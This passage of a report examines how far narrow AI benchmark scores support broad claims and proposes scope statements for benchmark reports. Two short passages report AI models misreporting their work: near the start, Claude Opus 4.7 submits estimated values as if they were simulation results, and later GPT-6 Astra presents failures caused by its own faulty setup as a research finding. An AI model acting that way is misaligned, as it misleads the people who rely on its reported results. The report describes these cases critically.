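These agents also worked in ways the task designers hadn't intended. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but most of the agents rarely used it and wrote scripts instead. An analysis of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in one scaffold traced about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. When the agent didn't know how a professional would do the job, it tended to improvise a script.

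One engineering task was to simulate how plastic fills a mould and report measurements such as pressure and cooling time. Opus 4.7 opened the right program and set up the simulation, but some of the values in the file it submitted were its own estimates instead of results from a finished simulation. The benchmark gave it 0.476 out of 1. An average of partial scores would count this as nearly half a success, although an engineer who received the file would have to run the simulation again.

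## When a score on a narrow test supports a broader claim

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Mathematics scores therefore predict the order of models on a programming test nearly as well as scores on another programming test do.

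The best argument for broad labels is that a score on a narrow test can predict performance on a wider range of tasks. A driving test covers only a few miles of road, but we accept it as evidence that someone can drive elsewhere. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. If the same is true of AI models, a benchmark of small Python bug fixes could be a good guide to software engineering ability in general, and the gaps in its coverage would matter much less.

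### Correlation, common factors and dimensions

The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Short bug fixes | Contest mathematics | Contract questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 40% | 58% |
| B | 83% | 55% | 52% |
| C | 85% | 48% | 63% |
| D | 87% | 62% | 75% |
| E | 89% | 70% | 71% |

For five models, the rank correlation is 1 − 6*S*/120, where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The bug-fix and mathematics rankings differ only for B and C, by one place each, so *S* is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. It is 0.8 between bug fixes and contracts, and 0.6 between mathematics and contracts.

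A common factor is a single number for each model that accounts for as much as possible of the pattern in all the columns. Here one dimension, running roughly from A to E, accounts for 84.7% of the variation in ranks. A second accounts for 13.6% and a third for 1.7%. The formula for the effective number of categories also works for dimensions:

1 / (0.847² + 0.136² + 0.017²) = 1.36

The three tests contain about as much separate information as 1.36 unrelated tests. The closer this number is to 1, the safer it is to predict a model's rank on one test from its rank on another.

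### How many dimensions real leaderboards have

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, treats benchmark coverage as a geometry problem. A model's abilities are like a solid object, and each benchmark is an X-ray of it from one angle. Objects of different shapes can produce the same X-rays, and more X-rays from almost the same angle do little to distinguish them.

Wang calculated the effective number of dimensions for three sets of tests, first for all the models and then for the half with the highest average scores.

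| Set of tests | Tests | Dimensions, all models | Dimensions, top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| Versions 1 and 2 combined | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |

Across all the models, one factor dominates because weak models do worse at nearly everything. But buyers mostly choose among strong models, whose scores on different tests are less correlated. Part of this drop in correlation is automatic, because selecting models by their average score removes much of the variation they share, and random error then makes up more of what is left. Buyers still have to work with the weaker correlations. Wang found 7.12 dimensions in a more varied set of 31 benchmarks that included agent tasks and writing.

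Wang also derives a limit on how different two models could be while getting the same scores. For the 12-test set, the limit is 27.6 standardised units, 385 times the gap between the top two models. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because every model's scores lie within 7.3 units of the average. No two models' scores can therefore be more than 14.6 units apart, so a limit of 27.6 doesn't exclude any possible difference.

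In 500 trials, Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks into two sets of six and compared how each set ranked the models. The top model differed between the two sets in 92% of the splits, and on average 2.83 of the top five differed. The leading models' scores were very close, so this is weak evidence against using a few tests to predict which models are broadly good, but strong evidence against using them to claim that a particular model is the best.

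Wang found that 7 of the 12 benchmarks give 90% coverage, meaning that they can account for 90% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks' own scores. The selection started with the most informative benchmark and repeatedly added whichever one contributed the most new information. Coverage does not measure how much real work the benchmarks test. If all 12 were copies of one exam, any one of them would give 100% coverage. The selected benchmarks also did not preserve the ranking of models any better than seven picked at random.

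Wang warns that the analysis is about what benchmarks can distinguish, not what models do, and that "no deployment claim follows". The number of dimensions depends on which models are sampled, so it isn't a fixed property of a benchmark.

### How much of the common factor is model size

A strong common factor also creates a problem for labels. Bean and colleagues explain that scores on a test of an ability should correlate with scores on other tests of that ability, and not with scores on tests of different abilities. If mathematics benchmarks predicted scores on geography quizzes as well as they predict each other, the label "mathematics" would be no more informative than "good at benchmarks".

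The factor may mostly reflect model size rather than an ability, because larger models do better at most things. Kearns (2026), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

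Kearns then tried to separate ability from both size and measurement error. A standard factor model treats each score as

score = loading × ability + error

The loading is how strongly a test depends on an ability. A test can depend on several abilities, each with its own loading. The error covers quirks of one test, such as a confusing answer format. Some other methods leave out the error term, so those quirks end up in the estimates of ability. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" keeps the error term and lets model size influence each ability. It connects ability to scores with an S-shaped curve, because a score can't rise above 100% or fall much below what guessing would get.

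In the standard model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks share. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns presents this as removing a factor that was really a stand-in for size. But Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve and no adjustment for size, and its factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. A finding that "one factor explains most of the variation" can therefore depend on the shape of the curve the researcher chose.

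The thesis also directly tests whether some scores predict others. Kearns hid one subtask at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict how the strongest fifth of models would do on the hidden one. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new method, 1.47 for an existing method without the error term, and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance. But both predicted better than size on every subtask, which is good evidence that test scores contain information about performance on other tests that model size doesn't. All 19 subtasks were multiple-choice puzzles, so the experiment can't show whether scores on them would predict how well a model drafts a contract.

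### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the common factor into a published score. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that it combines 41 benchmarks, and that models don't all need to have taken the same ones. When several models have taken two benchmarks, their results show which is harder, and enough of these comparisons put every model and benchmark on one scale. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

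expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, two of the benchmarks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML one of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

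The expected score always rises with *C*, so the formula predicts the same order of models on every benchmark. It can't predict a success rate without *D* and α, which nobody has estimated for a law firm's contract work, for example. To estimate them, the firm would have to test several models on its own contracts. Epoch AI accordingly calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" in its *FAQ* and recommends comparing models. It set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

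Even a buyer who uses a single overall score only to rank models can choose the wrong one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. These gaps are small, but a software company would have had more reason to try Fable first.

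The general index also has gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate index for that field. A correlation between two tests is evidence only about those tests, so if no benchmark covers a kind of work, the index can't show whether models that lead elsewhere also lead there.

### The same ranking at 85% and at 20%

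Suppose the five invented models also attempt a test of week-long programming projects, and models A to E score 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They rank in the same order on the short bug fixes, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is also 1, because each two-point gain on bug fixes goes with a five-point gain on projects. Yet the models average 85% on bug fixes and 20% on projects.

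A correlation can't reveal this difference because its formula subtracts each test's average before comparing the scores. Knowing that E beats A on bug fixes is a good reason to expect E to beat A on projects, but no reason to expect E to finish 89% of them.

Something similar happens with real tests. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of Remote Labor Index projects that each of three models completed to a standard clients would accept. All three models also have scores on OSWorld-Verified.

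| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 6.3% |
| Average | 82.7% | 10.1% |

The three models rank in the same order on the desktop test and the freelance projects, although that would happen by chance one time in six. The gaps between them differ in size. Fable 5 is 2.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the desktop test but completes almost twice as many freelance projects.

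Rankings transfer between benchmarks less well than a correlation of 0.73 suggests. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks with few results spread over a long period, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A buyer choosing between two models released within a few months of each other can't rely on such a correlation.

Developers can also train a model for one kind of test and gain little on related ones, as happened with small models trained for SWE-bench. A model can perform unevenly across fields even if no one intended it. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields but judged it bad at software engineering, one of the 11. In medicine, models' ranks also changed between InclusionMed's tests for clinicians and its test for administrators.

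### Benchmark scores and real work

The same pattern appears when researchers test models on tasks from their own jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Lee had reported the same two models at the top of the general ECI, so the index was a good guide to which models to try.

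High benchmark scores were a poor guide to whether AI models were ready to do research alone. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. But when Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on the length of the tested models' output too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that require judgement. Most benchmarks consist of clearly defined tasks because those are easier to grade.

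Newer models didn't change the conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two that then led the ECI, and none met the standard for employees.

These results partly depend on which tasks Epoch AI kept. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. As with SimpleQA, leaving out what models can already do makes them look less useful than they are across the whole job. The tasks also come from a single research organisation. The study is better evidence that systems with high benchmark scores can still produce unacceptable work than evidence of how much work AI systems can do in general.

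### How to decide whether to extend a claim

Before extending a claim from a narrow test to everything the test's label covers, a publisher or buyer should decide whether the claim is about rank or level. "Better than the rival at customer support" is a claim about rank, while "solves about 70% of customers' requests" is about level. Someone choosing between two products may need only the rank, but someone deciding whether staff must check every reply needs the level.

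The retailer from the customer-support example has a system that would solve 68.5% of its password, billing and refund requests. The benchmark has no delivery problems, which make up 20% of the retailer's customer-support work. Suppose the retailer also tested a rival system on the benchmark and it scored lower. The retailer wants to know whether the 68.5% rate or the lead over the rival would hold for customer support as a whole.

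It needs another test, with tasks that the label covers but the benchmark doesn't include. More password questions would mostly repeat what it already knows, so it takes 100 delivery requests from its records. A coding model tested on small Python bug fixes could be tested on adding new features in another language, and a medical model tested on exam questions could be tested on tasks in a patient's record. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for the broader claim when the new test differs more from the old one in subject, operation and environment.

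The retailer should write down its predictions before running the test. For rank, it predicts that its system will beat the rival again. For level, it predicts another 68.5%, with some allowance for luck. The standard error of the original estimate is 4.7 points, and that of a new result on 100 requests would be about 4.6, which together make

√(4.7² + 4.6²) = 6.6 points

Two standard errors either way give a range from 55% to 82%. A result outside it would be hard to explain by chance.

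Suppose the system solves 45 of the delivery requests and the rival solves 25. The prediction about rank is correct, since the gap of 20 points is about three times its standard error. This is modest support, because a coin toss would pick the winner of two systems half the time. Predicting the exact order of five systems would be much more convincing, because a random guess succeeds once in 120 tries. The test should compare systems that a buyer might choose between, since beating a model from three years ago is too easy.

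The prediction about level has failed, so the retailer can't use 68.5% as the success rate for customer support. It can either narrow the label to "password, billing and refund requests" or include the new result:

0.80 × 68.5% + 0.20 × 45% = 63.8%

The broad label is now justified for this retailer because there are test items for every kind of request on its list. A seller that can't run another test should use the narrow label.

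If both predictions had succeeded, the retailer would have had some reason to expect similar results on kinds of request that neither test included. It would still need a separate test for any request where a mistake could do serious harm, such as closing the wrong customer's account. It should also report every test it runs. If it ran ten and published only the one that matched its prediction, readers would think the claim was much safer than it is.

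## Writing the scope statement of a benchmark report

In a scope statement, the publisher of a benchmark report describes what the test included, in what shares, and what it left out. Because the benchmark's report lacked one, the retailer choosing a customer-support system had to tag 200 items to find out that the benchmark had no delivery problems and only 20 refund requests. Buyers who can't see the items don't have that option.

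### What 445 benchmark papers report

Benchmark makers already publish some of this information, and the review by Bean and colleagues indicates how much. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then discarded papers that weren't mainly about a new benchmark or that needed other media, such as audio. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, so the results may not apply to private tests such as AA-Briefcase.

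One reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. These answers bear on scope:

| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Reports scores for parts of the benchmark | About 80% |
| Offers evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Chooses at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Uses only items that were easy to get (a convenience sample) | 12.3% |
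| Uses a convenience sample for some of the items | A further 27.0% |
| Gives uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues describe the 27.0% in two ways. In their results section, they add it to the 12.3%, which would mean that 39.3% of benchmarks rely at least partly on convenience samples. In their recommendations, they give 27.0% as the share that use any convenience sampling.

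The scope figures are rough because reviewers often disagreed. Two reviewers independently answered the questions for 46 of the papers and gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average. The review's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.52 but was only 0.12 for how a benchmark's makers chose their items. For a yes-or-no question, this version of kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. Reviewers agreed 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defined what it measured, for a kappa of 0.07, so the 78.2% could easily have been quite different with other reviewers. A buyer who skims a paper is also unlikely to be able to tell whether it defines what it measures.

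Reviewers agreed much more often (92.7%) on whether a paper's claims fit its own definition, and they found a mismatch in only 18 cases. This suggests that benchmark makers rarely overclaim in their papers. However, the question was lenient, since a maker who starts with a broad definition can make a broad claim without a mismatch. Over-broad claims are probably more common later, when someone else gives the score a two-word label.

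Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark makers. On scope, they ask makers to define the phenomenon precisely, state which aspects of it they excluded, measure its components separately and choose items that represent the whole task. They also ask makers to explain any changes to reused data, report the number of items and the uncertainty, and discuss the benchmark's limitations. They recommend including the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every skipped item. That would be a big improvement, but a benchmark maker could complete the checklist without stating how many items fall in each category.

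### What existing standards ask for

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a template for documenting benchmarks, with fields for domains, languages, tasks, data source, size, limitations and "out-of-scope uses". These fields are useful, but the sample card for BBQ, a test of social bias, shows that a completed field can contain little information. BBQ covers several kinds of bias, including age, religion and disability, but the card gives its size only as a total of 58,492 examples, without the number for each kind. Under out-of-scope uses, the card lists deploying models without addressing their biases, an entry that doesn't identify any kind of bias the test leaves out.

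*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scores 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. The design criteria include whether a benchmark's makers define the tested ability, explain how the task relates to it, and describe how to interpret the score and how not to. The paper also recommends marking new versions clearly, but this isn't one of the 46 criteria, which leave out practices that depend on context or are hard for outsiders to check.

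A more recent scheme collects results as well as documentation. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine published scores, descriptions of benchmarks and details of models in one public database. Each score has a path that leads from a family of benchmarks down to a part of one benchmark and a scoring rule. Their example is the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The path shows that this is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a particular version, MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. (*EvalCards*, by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), is a separate proposal for short evaluation summaries.)

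This table compares the scope information that each scheme requests.

| Information | Bean and colleagues' checklist | *BenchmarkCards* | *BetterBench* | *Evaluation Cards* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the test leaves out | Yes | Yes | As part of its limitations | Yes |
| Where the items came from | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of items in each category | No | No | No | Not directly |
| Results for parts of the test | Yes | No | No | Yes |
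| Benchmark version | No | No | Recommended, not scored | No, but has the date of the run |
| Scaffold and permitted tools | No | Optional | No | Partly |

The biggest gap is the benchmark's composition. *Evaluation Cards* comes closest to covering it, because a publisher can enter each part of a benchmark as a separate result with its own number of items. This is optional, however, and a part such as "advanced" may not match the categories a buyer cares about.

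The median record for the 635 benchmarks in the database is only 10.7% complete, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. No result from an agent test includes the evaluation plan or its limits. But only 211 of the benchmarks have a matching description in the database, so the median benchmark probably has none, and its paper may contain much of the missing information. The 10.7% is therefore better evidence of how little a reader can find in one place than of how little benchmark makers have written down.

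The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published guidance on automated benchmarks, released as a draft in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the practices into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), under the draft, evaluators should qualify their claims and consider publishing the result for each item as well as the total. With item-level results, a reader who also has the items, or tags for them, can compute the benchmark's composition and the score for every category.

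In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published its own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its advice on scope repeats Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word. The guide also advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where they can and to consider how well a benchmark covers the relevant tasks. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, or agents, whose scores depend heavily on tools and limits. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and other work, including the checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

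### The eight fields

A scope statement that fills these gaps needs eight fields, whatever kind of label it explains.

| Field | What the publisher writes |
|---|---|
| Label | The narrowest description that is true of nearly all the items |
| Items | Where they came from, and how many remained after each filter |
| Composition | The number of items in each category, and where the categories came from |
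| Results | Items solved and attempted in each category, with an interval |
| Omissions | Parts of the labelled work with no items, or too few to measure |
| Version | The version of the benchmark, the date of the run, and any items skipped or changed |
| System | The model, scaffold, permitted tools, number of attempts, and limits on steps or cost |
| Claims | A claim the score supports, and a tempting one that it doesn't |

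A publisher can find the narrowest true label by starting with the broad one and adding whatever nearly all the items have in common. For SWE-bench Verified, "software engineering" becomes "Python software engineering", then "Python bug fixes", then "small Python bug fixes". Adding "in Django" would go too far, because 269 of the 500 issues come from other programs. The publisher has to decide what share counts as nearly all. An 85% cut-off would allow "bug fixes" here, and the composition field would list the exceptions.

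The items field should include the filters because they can remove some kinds of work more than others. A common filter keeps only tasks whose answers a program can grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards abilities that are easy for a machine to score. If the makers dropped every task that needed a human judge, they should say so in this field.

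To identify omissions, the publisher needs a list of what the label names, made before anyone looks at the results. In Hollek and colleagues' method, experts in the field first describe who will use the system and how, and declare what is out of scope. They then break the required behaviour into criteria that can each be checked in a single response. For example, a chatbot that answers questions during a measles outbreak must ask about a patient's vaccination status if it doesn't already know. Experts give more weight to criteria where failure would do more harm, and the final report gives the weighted share of criteria that the test exercised. A publisher of an ordinary benchmark could skip the weights and still list the criteria that the benchmark didn't test.

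The version and system fields explain why two scores on the same test can differ. *Evaluation Cards* compares scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from seven sources. Of the 172 models with scores from at least two sources, 82 had scores more than five points apart. One model, QwQ-32B, scored 11.96 in one source and 76.40 in another. A gap that large is probably due to the set-up or the scoring, but the benchmark's name and the score don't show which. Readers can rarely notice such gaps, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations in the database have results from only one organisation.

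The claims field should state how much supervision the system would have. The Princeton comment points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person who checks its work, but not to work alone. It also advises against treating a single run as proof that a system is reliable, because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time.

### Extra fields for each kind of label

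A domain label also needs fields for people, setting and jurisdiction. In healthcare, the people field covers both those who ask and those the answers are about, such as doctors asking about patients over 65. The setting might be a hospital records system or a chat window. The jurisdiction is the country whose law, guidelines or insurance rules determine the right answer. Rajkomar and colleagues' profile of consumer health queries is a good starting point for a medical publisher.

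For a component-task label, the publisher should state what the system received, what it searched and what counted as a correct result. For question answering, the most important detail is what information the system had when it answered. For retrieval, the publisher must describe the corpus, the rule for judging relevance and how the benchmark treats documents that nobody judged.

An agent-task label needs to state the operating system, the applications or websites, the methods the agent may use (such as clicking, typing commands or writing scripts) and the length of the tasks. The publisher should also report which methods the agent used. Task length is most useful when given as human working time, with the number of steps as a second measure.

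### Three labels rewritten

The systems, settings and scores in these examples are invented, but the descriptions of the benchmarks are real. The short forms are for a results table, and each abbreviates a full statement.

| Kind of label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Software engineering: 80% | Small Python bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified): 80% of 500 |
| Component task | Retrieval: 38 | Retrieval for hard questions (BRIGHT): nDCG@10 of 38 |
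| Agent task | Computer use: 86% | Short Linux desktop tasks (OSWorld-Verified): 86% of 361 |

The full statement for the software score could read:

> We tested the system on small Python bug fixes, using all 500 issues in the benchmark's August 2024 release. The issues come from 12 popular open-source Python programs, with 231 from Django. About 86% are bugs, and most of the rest are feature requests. The benchmark includes only issues whose fixes came with tests. Reviewers then removed issues with unclear descriptions or unfair tests, which made large features rarer. We ran the benchmark on November 3, 2026, and gave the system one attempt per issue, a terminal, a file editor, no internet access and a limit of $2. Its patches passed the tests for 400 issues (80%). It solved 175 of the 194 issues that reviewers thought would take an engineer under 15 minutes (90%, 95% interval 86% to 94%),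 204 of the 261 estimated at 15 minutes to 1 hour (78%, 73% to 83%), and 21 of the 45 estimated at over 1 hour (47%, 32% to 62%). The benchmark has no private code, no other programming languages and almost no refactoring, and it doesn't test whether a maintainer would accept a patch. The score supports the claim that the system's patches usually pass the tests for small, clearly described bugs in these projects. It does not show that the system can do 80% of a software engineer's work.

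An honest publisher would also have to mention OpenAI's findings about broken tasks and contamination, because these weaken even the narrow claim. The breakdown by time is the most useful part for a buyer, because the system fails about half of the issues that take more than an hour, and there are only 45 of these, too few to affect the total score much.

The retrieval statement needs more detail about the scoring:

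> We tested retrieval for hard questions by having the system rank documents for 1,384 queries in 12 datasets, seven with posts from the question site StackExchange and five with programming and mathematics problems. The system received the full text of each query and used a language model to rewrite it once before searching. In the StackExchange datasets, a passage is relevant if an accepted or popular answer linked to its page and three annotators agreed that it helps. In the others, a relevant document can be a solved problem that uses the same theorem. Documents that nobody judged count as irrelevant. The average nDCG@10 is 38.0, with equal weight for each dataset, and a separate table gives the number of queries, the score and an interval for every dataset. The benchmark has no short keyword searches or internal company documents. We used the original 2024 release and ran it on November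 3, 2026. The score can be used to compare the system with other retrievers on questions that share few words with the documents they need, but it does not mean that 38% of users would find an answer.

In this case, the narrower label helps the publisher. A score of 38 labeled only "retrieval" looks poor, especially if a rival reports 59 on easier queries. Readers will be much more impressed by the 38 if they know it came from the harder test.

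For the desktop score, the statement has to explain what the agent could do:

> We ran OSWorld-Verified on November 3, 2026, leaving out eight tasks that need Google Drive. The system completed 310 of the other 361 (86%), which are short tasks on a Linux desktop (Ubuntu) in programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and GIMP. The median task needs six clicks, keystrokes or text entries, and about 12% need more than 20. College students took a median of two minutes per task. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the system earns the point by reporting this. The system completed 160 of the 199 tasks that mostly need a mouse (80%, 95% interval 75% to 86%) and 150 of the 162 that commands or scripts can largely handle (93%, 95% interval 88% to 97%). It saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard, with a limit of 100 steps. It had no coding tool but could open a terminal, and it used one in 70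 tasks. About 10% of the tasks rely on live websites, which may have changed since the run. The benchmark has no Windows programs, no specialised business software and no tasks that take hours. The score supports the claim that the system can carry out short, clear instructions in common desktop programs, but it does not show that the system can do an office worker's job.

The counts of 199 and 162 tasks are calculated from Epoch AI's rounded percentages, so a real publisher would have to tag and count the tasks. A company whose stock-control program can be used only through a graphical interface should use the 80% figure rather than the 86%.

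### Whether long labels fit in a table

A full scope statement won't fit in a cell of a results table, but an accurate label need not be much longer than a vague one. "Small Python bug fixes" is only two characters longer than "Software engineering". Anthropic's table already has the name of the test under each label, so Anthropic would only need to change the label and add a link to the full statement.

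Readers also differ in how much detail they want. *Evaluation Cards* shows the same record in two ways. Researchers can see the settings and the scoring rule, while the default view for policymakers and other readers has short notes on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended users. A publisher with very little space should keep the caveat, since readers can't guess it from the label "software engineering" alone.

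### Whether publishing the composition helps developers cheat

When a benchmark's items are public, leaving its composition out of the report hides it only from people who don't have time to download and count the items, mostly buyers. A developer can already find out that 46% of a test concerns Django and train its model on Django. Training for the test is a reasonable worry, because the small models that researchers trained for SWE-bench gained little on other programming tasks.

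Publishing the composition of a private test does give developers new information. How much harm this does depends on how closely the composition matches real use. If refunds make up 40% of both the test and real requests, a developer who works hard on refunds will improve the system for 40% of customers. If they make up only 2% of real requests, the same effort is mostly wasted, but buyers have an even stronger reason to want the composition. Broad categories also reveal much less than narrow ones, and an entry such as "Refunds: 80 items" doesn't help anyone memorise an answer.

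The list of omissions carries a different risk, that developers may neglect whatever the test leaves out. The publisher can reduce this risk by adding one of the missing categories to the next version and announcing which one only after the results are in.

### Whether a private test can be described

A publisher can keep its questions secret and still describe them, as Artificial Analysis does with AA-Briefcase. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests AI models on data their developers can't see. Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that the first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that models that handle both images and text will analyse images. Readers therefore know the fields and the task without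 seeing the test images.

Outsiders have to trust the description, which is the harder problem. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) complain that the owner of a private benchmark has sole control of the tasks and the scoring. They propose PeerBench, a shared testing platform where test writers publish a hash of each item before the test. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. After the test, the platform reveals a random selection of items so that anyone can check them against their hashes. It also retires some items in every round and releases them for research.

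A publisher could use the same method to let buyers check a scope statement. It would hash each item together with its category before the test, then reveal a random sample afterwards. If the statement lists refunds as 40% of the items, a random sample of 50 should contain about 20. Buyers would have good reason to reject the statement if the sample contained only three. This method requires a large supply of items, because the revealed ones can't be used as secret questions again. The publisher of a small private benchmark could instead let an independent auditor read the items and confirm the counts.

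### Whether small slices are too noisy to publish

A slice of twenty items gives a rough result, and readers may make too much of a 10-point difference between two systems. But if the report leaves the slice out, a buyer who needs refunds handled has to rely on the total score, which may be a far worse guide than a rough score for refunds. The best format is a count with an interval, such as "8 of 20 (19% to 61%)", because readers can see from the small count that the result is rough.

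The usual formula for the standard error fails when a system solves every item in a slice or none of them. It then gives zero, as if six successes out of six proved that the system never fails. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this. If a system solves all *n* items, the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval is

*n* / (*n* + 3.84)

If a system answers every item correctly, the lower bound of the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its accuracy is 61% with six items and 84% with 20. A system with a perfect score on six psychiatry questions could therefore plausibly fail more than a third of similar ones.

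In AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each item's difficulty as well as each AI model's performance. In many cases, this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods did. It depends on assumptions about how items and AI models vary, so a publisher who uses it should also print the raw counts.

If a slice is still too small, the publisher can merge it with a similar one or list it under omissions as "too few to measure". The publisher should choose which slices to merge by what the categories mean rather than by their results, since combining a weak slice with a strong one would hide the weakness. In a table of 20 slices with 95% intervals, about one interval will miss the true rate by chance, so a single surprising slice is a reason for buyers to test more items of that kind before choosing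 a system.
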